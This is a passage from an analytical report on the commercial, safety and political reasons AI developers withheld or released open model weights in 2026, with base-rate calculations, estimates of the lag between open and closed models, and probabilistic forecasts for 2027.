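| Alibaba, Qwen4-Max | November 2026 | Closure | None | Cheaper design, Chinese export proposal | Probably revenue | None by early December |

Revenue is the likely main trigger in eight cases, dangerous capability in three, incidents in three, and state pressure in one. These are judgements, and those on Muse Spark and Qwen4-Max are the least certain. Developers later ended or loosened nine of the fifteen restrictions.

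### Judging the four triggers

AlphaFold 3 provides the strongest evidence for revenue as a trigger, because Google DeepMind's managers openly gave a commercial reason and the final terms matched it. The evidence about Alibaba is also direct. Cheung and Wang cite a January 2026 report in the Chinese outlet The Paper that Alibaba's technical team wanted to release weights in full while managers cared more about API revenue. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the heads of other Chinese laboratories also described Alibaba's closed models as a business decision at a conference in Shanghai in July.

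Alibaba is also the hardest case to explain by revenue, because it had the same sales target when it opened Qwen3.8-Max. Moonshot and Z.ai earn most of their income by selling access to their models but still publish the weights, perhaps for commercial reasons. Graylin and colleagues report that text services earn little inside China, so laboratories there increasingly depend on foreign customers. Li Zixuan's point about Z.ai's American customers suggests that publishing weights is partly a way to sell to them.

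GLM-5.3 is the strongest evidence that dangerous capabilities lead developers to stop releasing weights, since Z.ai measured a specific danger, announced it and waited to release the weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro is the strongest evidence against this, since Moonshot published the weights even though its own test showed a huge rise in hacking ability.

A formula in Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, helps explain why danger might change how a company releases a model but not whether it does. Commey assumes that a private developer wants to maximise

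profit − χ × harm to society,

where χ is the share of the harm that the developer itself bears, for example through lawsuits. Suppose that publishing a model would add $50 million to profit and cause $1 billion in expected harm. A developer that bears 1% of the harm counts only $10 million of it, so it publishes. It would withhold the weights only if it bore more than 5%. A short delay or some filtering costs much less than $50 million, so the same developer may still think those worthwhile.

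Chinese developers may have a particularly low χ. Graylin and colleagues found that leading labs in China generally treat safety as following rules, and that regulators there mainly worry about politically sensitive content.

Even a developer that cared about all the harm might publish, because withholding a model delays only people who can't get a similar one elsewhere. In Commey's illustrative baseline settings, sophisticated attackers have a 61% chance of finding an adequate substitute within a year, compared with 50% for ordinary defenders. Keeping the weights private would then delay defenders longer than those attackers. Publication could still do more harm overall, because it also helps casual criminals who would never have found a substitute.

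Meta's refusal to license its image-reading models to Europeans is the one fairly clear case of state pressure, though the weights stayed available elsewhere. The strongest evidence against state pressure as a general explanation is that Moonshot and MiniMax published models above China's proposed size limit. Chinese laboratory heads told Graylin and colleagues in July that officials had not pressed them to close models, although the press was reporting talks about export limits. Graylin suggests that the laboratories did not yet know about the plans, that officials disagreed among themselves, or that the planned limits were narrower than a general move to closed weights. The October proposal best fits the last explanation. Still, the laboratory heads might not have told foreign visitors about any official pressure.

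VibeVoice is the best evidence that incidents influence release decisions, because Microsoft changed how it released its next speech generator. But after the much bigger leak of LLaMA, Meta made Llama 2 available to almost everyone. Incidents seem to affect particular products more than a company's policy on releasing weights.

### Developers that stayed open or opened up

A list of restrictions leaves out companies that faced the same pressures and kept publishing. The most important is DeepSeek, which has kept its licences permissive despite competition from other hosts, misuse by hackers and a ban in American federal agencies. Graylin and colleagues report that it intends to stay open. They describe it as partly state-owned and without a conventional business model. Investors value its reputation as a national champion and expect the state to ensure its success.

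Nvidia, which publishes the Nemotron models, makes money from chip sales. Interconnects calls this the "one great reason to be open" and says no other company has as obvious a motive. Ai2, which makes OLMo, is a non-profit. DeepSeek, Nvidia and Ai2 therefore all depend less on selling access to their models than OpenAI or Moonshot does. That supports the revenue explanation, but it also makes them imperfect comparisons, because they never had quite the same incentive to close their models. Meta's closure of Muse Spark also shows that income from other sources allows a developer to stay open but doesn't guarantee that it will.

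DeepSeek's R1 also led some closed companies to release model weights, including Z.ai, then better known as Zhipu. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) reports that Baidu, which had also been closed, began releasing the weights of some flagship models. Baidu's later ERNIE 5.0 is closed. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, faced the same competition from DeepSeek but kept its Doubao models closed throughout, according to Cheung and Wang.

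Elon Musk's company xAI has followed another policy, which is to publish old models, at almost no loss in sales. It released the weights of Grok-1 in March 2024. In February 2025 Musk said xAI would open Grok 2 once Grok 3 was mature, probably within a few months. xAI released Grok 2 that August, later than he had suggested and after Grok 4 was already out, under a licence that forbids using it to train other companies' models. Musk then promised Grok 3's weights in about six months, which would have been February 2026, but there is no clear sign that xAI met that date.

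Companies may become more willing to publish weights if customers start paying mainly for other things. Interconnects points out that current AI products also depend on tools and on the software that connects them to the model. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* draws a parallel with free software since the 1990s, arguing that companies that controlled distribution, infrastructure or customer relationships generally found ways to make money from it. Even so, Interconnects expects companies to become less open in the coming years.

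### When closing pays, according to economists

A common claim is that developers open their models when they are behind and close them when they are ahead. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) gives this claim an economic basis by considering a technology company whose language model is at least as good as the best free one. In each period the company can publish the model, which it can't undo, or keep it closed and sell access. If it publishes, outsiders improve the model, and the company's own products benefit. If it keeps the model closed, it earns revenue, but outsiders work on the free rival instead.

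Customers will pay more for access when the company has a larger lead over the free model. Habibi proves that if there is a lead at which publishing and closing are worth the same, the company should publish below that lead and close above it. Suppose, with invented figures, that outside improvements would be worth $30 million to the company and that each point of lead adds $3 million in sales of access. The company should publish if its lead is 5 points, which would bring in $15 million in sales, and close if its lead is 15 points, which would bring in $45 million. If another developer then releases a free model that cuts the lead from 15 points to 7, sales fall to $21 million and publishing becomes the better choice.

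Company size also matters. A small company has few products that would benefit from outside improvements, and a very large one can make most improvements itself. Habibi therefore expects medium to large companies to be the most open, which fits Meta in its Llama years.

He also tested the idea on 86 models, using MMLU, a benchmark of general knowledge scored out of 100. A lead of 10 points over the best open model was associated with a 10 to 11 percentage point lower chance of open release. Google, Meta and Microsoft were about 21 percentage points more likely to publish than other for-profit developers with similar models. The correlation between lead and release can't separate commercial motives from safety motives, because a model far ahead of every open one is both more valuable to sell and more dangerous to publish, since attackers have no equally good substitute.

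In *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025), what matters is how well a model performs, rather than how far it is ahead of others. One company builds a general model and another adapts it for customers. The builder of a closed model receives a negotiated share of the income and pays to run the model. The builder of an open model receives only indirect benefits, such as a better reputation, and pays to document and release the model. These costs rise with the model's performance.

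Their formulas can be used to calculate when a builder switches from open to closed. Suppose there is no regulation, the negotiated share is 0.5, the reputational benefit is 0.8 per unit of final performance, and running costs are 0.1. If a model's starting performance is 0.3, the builder earns 0.30 from full openness and 0.12 from an almost fully closed release, because a weak model needs outside help to become useful. If starting performance is 1.0, the builder earns 0.16 from full openness and 0.40 from the almost fully closed release, because a strong model can be sold as it is. The builder earns the same either way when starting performance is 0.6.

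Both theories link closure to better models. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, show that a company might close without any change in quality. They assume that the original developer and a later competitor have equally good models. Openness makes the first model easier to adapt, but also helps customers switch to the competitor. Customers who have used the first model for a while know how to work with it, which gives them a reason to stay. The number k measures how much this experience is worth. The developer keeps the customer only if

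k × amount of earlier use ≥ openness.

The developer has three sensible strategies. It can be fully open at a high price and let the customer leave later ("Harvest"), restrict openness at a high price to keep the customer ("Defend"), or cut its price so that the customer gains enough experience to stay even if the model is fairly open ("Dominate"). The table uses settings from one of the paper's illustrations, in which openness runs from 0 to 1.5, the high price is 2.5 and the low price is 0.5.

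| Value of experience, k | Profit from Harvest | Profit from Defend | Profit from Dominate | Openness under the best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 7.8 | 6.8 | 5.1 | 1.50 |
| 0.20 | 7.8 | 7.9 | 7.2 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 7.8 | 8.6 | 9.0 | 1.29 |

Openness falls sharply and then recovers, although neither model has improved. A developer can therefore reverse its policy twice because its customers have become more attached to its product. This might describe a company trying to turn free users into paying ones, but nobody has measured k for Meta or Alibaba.

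Xu and colleagues also assume that the developer controls the price of access however open its model is. In practice, other companies can host published weights and charge less than the developer, which is the problem Moonshot's revenue gate addresses. The theory therefore explains competition from a different model better than competition from another copy of the same one.

Competition among several developers is harder still to analyse. *Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) studies a winner-takes-all race in which developers may publish some or all of their work. Even determining whether the race has a stable set of all-or-nothing choices is NP-hard in general, so no known method can do it quickly for every large case.

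### Do developers open when behind and close when ahead?

The claim has two versions, because a company can be behind the best closed models and ahead of the best open ones. Habibi's theory is about a company's lead over open models, while commentators more often mean how it compares with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

| Model and decision | Compared with the best closed rivals | Compared with the best open rivals | Which version fits |
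|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, closed in 2020 | Ahead | Far ahead | Both |
| Muse Spark, closed in April 2026 | Behind | Ahead | Habibi's |
| Kimi K3, published in July 2026 | Behind | Ahead | The commentators' |
| Qwen3.8-Max, published in August 2026 | Behind | Behind | Both |
| Qwen4-Max, closed in November 2026 | Behind | Behind on at least one major test | Neither |

Meta closed Muse Spark, which ranked fourth on that index but was ahead of every open model, since all three companies above it sold closed models. Meta therefore had something to sell that customers could not download. By August, Kimi K3 had appeared and Meta's lead over open models had shrunk or disappeared, which made publishing more attractive. Habibi's version fits both of Meta's decisions, while the popular version fits only the second.

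Kimi K3 poses the opposite problem, because Moonshot released its weights even though it was the leading open model. Its lead may have been too small to justify closing, or the shortage of computing power may have made outside hosts unusually valuable. Nobody knows exactly how large a lead should make Moonshot close, so the theory can fit almost any single case after the fact.

Some companies that trail on both measures still keep their weights closed. Alibaba closed Qwen4-Max, and Zhipu kept its flagship closed until R1 changed its leaders' minds. *Not 'Used to Losing'* (Pearl, 2026) relays an account from unnamed insiders that Musk told staff in August 2026 that xAI had "fallen behind". He planned to catch up through SpaceX's $60 billion purchase of the coding company Cursor. A trailing company may hope to win paying customers with a better product, a lower price or an existing sales network,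 even if its model is not the best.

A company that is behind its competitors has less income to lose by releasing weights, but it releases them only if it also expects to gain something, such as attention, outside help or hosting capacity. With that condition added, the explanation fits most of the cases but is much less useful for prediction, because outsiders rarely know what a company expects to gain.

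### Weak points in the evidence

The fifteen restrictions come from ten developers, five of which appear twice. Only three restrictions are full closures. All three are attributed to revenue, but that number would fall to two if private pressure from Beijing turned out to explain Qwen4-Max. Baidu and xAI might also count as closures, since both published a leading model and then kept later ones private, but too little is public about their reasons to assign a trigger.

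Several possible causes also occur at the same time. R1 gave OpenAI both commercial and safety arguments for releasing weights, and a company that pulls ahead has both kinds of reason to stop releasing them. Comparing companies only partly helps to separate these causes, because DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba differ in how they earn money, which governments they answer to and how much computing power they have.

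Companies tend to give reasons that make them look good. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) notes that observers saw AI companies become more secretive just as their models became economically useful. Companies that publish weights also give attractive reasons, such as spreading power or helping defenders. Less flattering admissions deserve more trust. Sutskever's admission about GPT-4 and DeepMind's about AlphaFold 3 both point to revenue, which makes that explanation stronger than the number of cases alone would suggest.

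Dangerous capability is the hardest gap to fill. Tse and colleagues propose that developers publish low-risk models in full, use staged or restricted release for a middle group, and suspend release when a model crosses a "red line". Z.ai treated GLM-5.3 much like a model in the middle group. But Tse and colleagues acknowledge that risk thresholds specific to open-weight models "have not yet been articulated", so outsiders can't tell how close GLM-5.3 came to the point where Z.ai would have stopped.

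Meta came closest to admitting that a model had crossed a threshold that would forbid releasing its weights when it rated Muse Spark High. No company that depends on open releases for its reputation and customers has publicly said that one of its own models crossed such a threshold. Their models may all have stayed below it, or the companies may have assessed them leniently.

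## Forecasts of which developers will stop releasing weights

Forecasters have often expected open releases to end sooner than they did. Meta and Alibaba each changed course twice in 2026, though many forecasters had treated closure as a single, permanent event. Counting such changes of course suggests that a developer with an open flagship has roughly a one in eight to one in four chance of withholding the weights of a later flagship within a year. The counts are very small, so a useful forecast also has to account for what each company sells, who funds it and how dangerous its next model is likely to be.

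### How earlier forecasts fared

In March 2025 the policy analyst Dean Ball predicted that DeepSeek would keep opening its frontier models for "12 months, max". Users of Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events, traded on whether he was right. Under the rules of the market, *DeepSeek open-source frontier model after 3/23/25?*, one open release of DeepSeek's best model was enough to settle the question against him. The market closed that June, less than three months after it opened, after DeepSeek published an updated R1, so its result could not show whether DeepSeek stopped later. Ball was still wrong, because DeepSeek later published V4-Pro. *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) also lists a DeepSeek model from October 2026 under the MIT licence, nineteen months after his forecast.

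Forecasting questions about Meta were badly chosen because they were tied to the Llama name. Traders in Manifold's *When will Meta release Llama 5?* bet on the release date of a model that has not appeared, because Meta's next flagship was Muse Spark. A related market gave a 27% chance that Meta would start charging for its Llama models. Meta did start charging developers for model access in 2026, but under the Muse name.

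The technology writer M. G. Siegler guessed at Meta's plans for Watermelon, a stronger model that Meta had not yet released. According to Kitson, Meta launched Muse Wonder in October and kept it proprietary, and Wang cited security and performance as reasons. Nobody has confirmed that Wonder is Watermelon, so it is too early to judge Siegler's guess.

The State of AI Report, an annual survey of the industry, makes about ten predictions each year and grades them the next. In 2025 it predicted that a major AI laboratory would return to open-sourcing frontier models to win over the Trump administration. State of AI Report's *Open Models Are Now Geopolitics* said the strong version of this prediction required a major frontier laboratory to release, or commit to releasing, a model at or near the frontier and to justify doing so in terms of American competitiveness or policy.

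State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) grades the prediction as correct, citing open models from Nvidia and the coding company Poolside, a commitment to open weights by the start-up Reflection AI, and support for open weights from major laboratories. That evidence hardly satisfies the prediction. The grade is still right because Meta promised in August to open its best model, which Zuckerberg presented as a matter of American leadership, but the published verdict does not mention Meta.

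The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had put the chance at only 15% in *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions*. He also got estimates of 22% from GPT-5-Pro and 25% from Claude Sonnet. He reasoned that xAI was the only realistic candidate because Meta was already releasing its weights openly. He did not account for the possibility that Meta would stop releasing weights and later resume.

State of AI Report graded an older prediction even more generously. In 2018 it predicted that a major research institution would stop publishing key work because of geopolitical concerns, and it later counted GPT-2 as part of the evidence. OpenAI had cited misuse, not geopolitics, for withholding the full model, which it published within nine months. Overall, the report counts 33 of its predictions as hits, 13 as partial hits and 23 as misses, so fewer than half fully came true. None of its nine forecasts for 2027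 is about a developer's decision to publish weights. The closest is that an AI-led cyberattack will steal a closed model's weights.

Predictions that Beijing would close China's models have been the most persistent. Webster dates them back to R1's release in January 2025. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reports that in July 2026, after GLM-5.2 had narrowed the gap with American models, analysts were warning that regulation might be about to change. They were right that rules were coming, as Beijing proposed its export controls three months later, but the open releases continued. In The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke concludes that Beijing is making clear that it can cut off the supply, but isn't doing so. Many of these warnings had no deadline, so they could never be shown to be wrong.

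Some prediction market prices contain almost no information because so little money has been traded. In July 2026, Polymarket traders put the chance that the US government would remove public access to a major Chinese model that year at 22%, but Orrery's *The market moved* shows that they had traded only $24.63 in total.

Small details of a question can also decide its result. Traders in Manifold's *Weights in largest open-weight AI model before July 2026?* (2025) gave a 65% chance to an open model with at least two trillion parameters. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, but Moonshot published its weights 26 days after the deadline. *Will there be a frontier open-source AI model on January 1* (RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison, 2023), on the forecasting site Metaculus, covers several years. Metaculus settled the question as no for 2024 and yes for 2025, then annulled it for 2026.

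Forecasts of what open models can do have been more accurate than forecasts of developers' release policies. In April 2026, the forecasting group Sentinel estimated when an open model would be as capable as Anthropic's Mythos. Its average estimate was 15 December 2026, with a 90% range from May 2026 to May 2028. That was close, at least for hacking. GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview on one test in August, and the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which roughly matched the later Mythos 5, came out in November.

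### Counting closures and reopenings in 2026

Eight notable language model developers had an open flagship at the end of 2025.

| Developer | Open flagship around the end of 2025 | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | Closed since April |
| DeepSeek | V3 series | Open |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2 | Open |
| Z.ai | GLM-4 series | Open |
| MiniMax | M2 | Open |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 3 | Counted as open, though Large 4's weights were still missing in mid-October |
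| Nvidia | Nemotron | Open |
| Ai2 | Olmo 3 | No known closure |

One of the eight developers stopped releasing weights, a yearly rate of 12.5%. Because the sample is so small, the standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 0.3% to 53%. If Mistral never publishes the weights of Large 4, the count becomes two of eight, or 25%. If the list should include Xiaomi, whose MiMo-V2.6-Pro led the open models on one ranking in October, the count becomes one of nine.

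Four other developers, OpenAI, Alibaba, xAI and Baidu, had once released the weights of a flagship model but had a closed flagship at the end of 2025. Only Alibaba reopened in 2026, by publishing the weights of Qwen3.8-Max. The reopening rate is therefore 25%, with a range of 0.6% to 81%. Baidu's place in this group is the least certain, because its closed ERNIE 5.0 could also count as a recent closure after the open releases that Stanford HAI described.

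These two rates imply a long-run balance. Call the yearly closure rate c, the yearly reopening rate r, and the share of developers with closed flagships x. The share stops changing when as many developers close as reopen:

c × (1 − x) = r × x, which gives x = c / (c + r).

With c = 0.125 and r = 0.25, the long-run closed share is 0.125 / 0.375, or one third. The actual share at the end of 2025 happened to be the same, at four of twelve developers. By early December 2026 it was five of twelve, because Meta had joined the closed group. Alibaba had left the group but returned.

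This count leaves out Alibaba's November closure because Alibaba started the year closed and so wasn't among the original eight developers. Another option is to count every change and divide by the total time developers spent open or closed. For example, Meta had an open flagship for about 0.27 years before April, and Alibaba had one for about 0.26 years between August and November.

| Method | Closures | Reopenings | c | r | Long-run closed share |
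|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count developers by their status at the start of the year | 1 of 8 | 1 of 4 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 33% |
| Count every change | 2 in 7.0 developer-years | 1 in 4.1 developer-years | 0.29 | 0.24 | 54% |
| Count every change, and treat Muse Spark Open as a reopening | 2 in 7.1 developer-years | 2 in 4.0 developer-years | 0.28 | 0.50 | 36% |

A closure rate of 0.29 per developer-year means about a 25% chance of closing within one year. The long-run closed share is much less certain than the differences in the table suggest. It is below 1% with the lowest plausible closure rate and the highest plausible reopening rate, and 99% with the opposite combination.

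The formula also treats all developers alike, and the resulting average doesn't describe Nvidia, OpenAI or Mistral well. Nvidia sells chips and has little reason to stop releasing weights. OpenAI has kept its flagships closed since 2020. Mistral has switched between open and closed flagships several times.

Developers don't decide independently either. A Chinese licensing rule or an American limit on chips could lead several companies to stop releasing weights in the same month. The formula also has only two categories, so it cannot represent Meta's current policy of publishing a strong model just after launching a better one.

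Even if more of the twelve developers stop releasing weights, users could still have more good open models than before, because other companies are releasing them. Reflection released its first model, Beam, in October 2026. Brand and Lambert call it the strongest American open model under a permissive licence. Amazon released the weights of Ergo on 1 December.

### Signs that might precede a closure

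A stricter licence is a weak sign that a developer will stop releasing weights, because most of the developers that added revenue gates in 2026 kept publishing. Licences can still help in comparing companies. DeepSeek has kept the MIT licence, which Brand and Lambert find notable while other developers' licences are becoming "more bespoke and exclusionary".

The wait between a model's announcement and the release of its weights is more informative, especially if the developer launches a better model in the meantime. A developer that always does this can keep every promise to publish without ever having an open flagship. Moonshot waited 11 days with Kimi K3 and 12 with K3.1 Pro, so its delays aren't getting noticeably longer. Meta published the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 66 days after promising them in August, and by then Muse Wonder had replaced it as the flagship.

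*Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) describes how a developer can also lose attention by delaying a release. Mistral and Reflection announced their new models' scores, but Meta published the weights of a stronger model before either company had released its own. Such competition discourages long delays while several companies are trying to lead the same market.

Outsiders can sometimes predict an open release. Three days before Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro, Brand and Lambert noted that technical details of the model had begun to appear in public software libraries. Companies that host models need these libraries to support a model on the day its weights are released. If Moonshot announced its next flagship without this support in progress, there would be reason to doubt a promise to release the weights soon.

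New investors may push a company to earn more from its models. *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026) reports that DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion in October, with backing from Tencent. One report put the possible total at $15 billion. Moonshot was pursuing a share listing in July, according to a Reuters report that Krywko links to. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026) also expects economics to matter more than ability in the long run.

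Outside money doesn't always lead a developer to stop releasing weights, though. MiniMax is publicly traded and still published M4. After news of the funding round, DeepSeek released DeepInfer, the software it uses to run its models efficiently. Brand and Lambert report estimates that DeepSeek earns a gross margin of up to 90% when it sells access to models running on this software, and they expect hosting companies to adopt it quickly. A company preparing to protect its API income probably wouldn't have given its competitors such a tool.

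Official approvals would help forecast which developers will stop releasing weights if China published them regularly. According to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), an account linked to state television said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open releases and overseas licensing. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) quotes the same account as saying that companies "can continue with their commercialization efforts as usual".

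Two successful registrations are encouraging but weak evidence. Even if officials rejected three in four companies, the first two would both pass one time in sixteen. Registration is also easier to complete than a licence application, and the government had a reason to publicise successes while foreign customers were worried. Brand and Lambert thought the reaction to the October proposal was overblown, given the promised automatic approvals. They acknowledged that many people in geopolitical circles take the proposal more seriously because Beijing could later use the framework to regulate its AI industry.

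Risk ratings would be the best sign that a developer will stop releasing weights because of dangerous capabilities, but few developers of open models publish them. Meta has published risk ratings, but when it launched Muse Spark Open it said only that the model met its internal thresholds, according to Chen (2026) in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*.

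### When open models could match GPT-6.2 Astra at hacking

OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026 and rates it "Critical" for hacking, the highest level in its safety policy. The lag between closed and open models gives a rough date for when someone might release the weights of a model with similar hacking skills. That date matters for forecasting closures because no developer of open-weight models has yet had to decide what to do with a flagship that dangerous.

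Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures a model's lag by counting the days from when a closed model with an equal or better score on a combined index first became publicly available to when the open model's weights were released. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December its lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared. DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind at release, Kimi K3 was 95, and Amazon's Ergo was 175.

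Raschka's first figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro includes the 12 days Moonshot waited before publishing. Without the wait, the model would have been 52 days behind. A longer wait thus increases the measured lag even if the developer's research is progressing as fast as before.

Other methods give longer lags. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its general index of ability. Mozilla finds about 4.4 months when it compares the length of tasks that models can complete. Across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of four to six months on public ones and eight to ten months on private ones. The private benchmarks may be more realistic, because developers can tune their models to public ones, deliberately or not. Interconnects gives the widest range, 6 to 18 months.

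Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its estimate on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, where GLM-5.3 was the best open model. The UK AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to seven months. In the institute's tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro roughly matched Mythos 5, which came out about five months before Kimi's weights did.

| Basis for the lag | Lag | A match with GPT-6.2 Astra |
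|---|---|---|
| General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro at release | 64 days | Mid-January 2027 |
| General ability, Kimi K3 at release | 95 days | Mid-February 2027 |
| General ability, average for 2026 | 4 months | Mid-March 2027 |
| Hacking, UK institute's range | 4 to 7 months | Mid-March to mid-June 2027 |
| Hacking, Epoch AI's index | 6 to 7 months | Mid-May to mid-June 2027 |
| General ability, private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months | Mid-July to mid-September 2027 |

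The estimates based on hacking deserve the most weight, and they point to spring 2027. OpenAI rated the earlier GPT-6 Astra Critical in September 2026, so an open model could reach that rating somewhat before it matches GPT-6.2 Astra.

A late arrival is more likely than an early one. Z.ai and Moonshot both expected American chip limits to slow their next models, and Sentinel named chips as the main obstacle to Chinese progress. Developers may remove more hacking material from their training data, as Moonshot did. Past lags may also be a poor guide if Astra's hacking ability was an unusually large jump.

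The gap between open and closed models has not shrunk steadily. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* found that DeepSeek V3 nearly matched GPT-4o in December 2024, with a combined score of 94.1 against 95.5. Tunguz writes that open and closed models stayed close for nearly a year after R1, before closed models pulled ahead again. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin studied how quickly open models had been catching up and predicted that a frontier open model would be released on that date. That day, Raschka scored Kimi K3.1 Pro at 337 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 368.

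All these estimates are based only on models that developers chose to publish. If Moonshot trained a model as good at hacking as Astra and kept it private, the measured lag would grow even though Moonshot had caught up. An unusually long lag by the summer of 2027 could therefore mean either that open developers have fallen behind or that one of them has decided not to publish.

### Eight forecasts for 2027

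The probabilities below are this report's own judgement. In the forecasts about closure, a flagship is the model its developer calls at launch its most capable. A developer "closes" if it launches a new flagship between 1 January and 30 September 2027 and doesn't publish the weights within 90 days of launch. A restrictive licence doesn't count as closure as long as anyone can download the weights.

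| Forecast | Probability | Deadline | Resolves yes if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta reopens its flagship | 15% | 31 December 2027 | Meta publishes the weights of a language model while it is still Meta's most capable public one |
| Alibaba opens another Max model | 45% | 31 December 2027 | Alibaba officially publishes the weights of Qwen4-Max or a later Max model |
| Moonshot closes | 20% | 31 December 2027 | Moonshot meets the definition of closure above |
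| DeepSeek closes | 10% | 31 December 2027 | DeepSeek meets the definition of closure above |
| At least one of DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax closes | 45% | 31 December 2027 | Any of the four meets the definition of closure above |
| China refuses an open release | 10% | 31 December 2027 | A ministry or the developer confirms, or two established news organisations independently report, that officials blocked the release of a named, finished model's weights |
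| An open model matches GPT-6.2 Astra at hacking | 60% | 30 September 2027 | The UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart or Epoch AI reports that a downloadable model scored at least as high as GPT-6.2 Astra on a set of hacking tests |
| A developer closes because of danger | 15% | 31 December 2027 | A developer whose previous flagship was open closes and publicly gives dangerous ability as the main reason |

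**Meta.** Meta's chance of reopening in a given year is below the overall rate of about 25%, because it has just begun to sell Wonder at a high price and can satisfy supporters of open models by publishing its second-best model, as it did in October. That chance should rise if few developers pay for Wonder or if a free Chinese model overtakes it. It should fall if Meta rates its next model High for both hacking and biological weapons.

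**Alibaba.** Alibaba has launched six Max models since January 2025, including a preview, and opened one. If it launches three more in 2027 and each has a one in six chance of being opened, the chance that it opens at least one is 42% (1 − (5/6)³). The forecast is slightly higher than that because Alibaba might also publish Qwen4-Max late. Weak sales of Qwen4-Max would make an open release more likely, since Alibaba opened Qwen3.8-Max when it faced a strong free competitor. A long series of only small Qwen4 releases would make an open release less likely.

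**Moonshot.** The 20% forecast is within the range that the 2026 counts suggest. A share listing could increase the pressure for revenue, and Moonshot's lead among open models gives it something to sell. But Moonshot has published its recent flagships within two weeks, and its licence already lets it charge large hosting companies, which both make stopping less likely. Signs that those companies aren't paying would raise the probability of stopping considerably. An early promise to publish the next model's weights by a specific date would lower it.

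**DeepSeek** has the strongest record of openness among the large Chinese developers, and the release of DeepInfer suggests that its new investors have not yet changed its policy. The clearest early warnings would be a switch from the MIT licence to one with a revenue threshold, or a flagship model offered only through the API for more than a month.

**The four Chinese developers together.** Z.ai has a 15% chance of stopping its weight releases and MiniMax 20%. If all four developers decided independently, the chance of at least one closure would be about 51%. But they face the same price competition, chip shortage and regulator, so closures would tend to happen together, which makes a year with none more likely. The forecast is therefore slightly lower, at 45%. Because this is still much higher than the chance for any single company, one closure in 2027 would not by itself be evidence that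 China had turned against open models.

**A Chinese refusal.** Chinese officials had blocked no known open release by early December 2026, and they have promised almost automatic approval. A private refusal is perhaps twice as likely as one that counts under this forecast's rule. The forecast would rise to about 30% if the final export catalogue dropped the special treatment of open-source releases. It would fall to 5% or less if several approvals of models above the size limit were published.

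The lag estimates suggest that an open model will match GPT-6.2 Astra before the summer, but testing also takes time, and the UK institute reported on Kimi K3.1 Pro about five weeks after its weights came out. The forecast also allows for chip shortages and for the possibility that a developer withholds such a model. If no open model has beaten K3.1 Pro on hacking tests by the end of April 2027, the probability of a match should fall below 40%.

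**Closure because of danger.** If an open developer trains a model with Astra's hacking skills, it will have a stronger safety reason to withhold the weights than any developer of open models has had. But Z.ai and Moonshot have preferred short delays and filtering, and a company that closes for money may give no reason, as Alibaba did in November. A serious attack that investigators trace to one developer's published weights would raise the probability of a closure for safety reasons more than any test result would. The probability would fall if a Critical-level open model came out and caused no visible harm for several months, because other developers could cite it to justify releasing their own.
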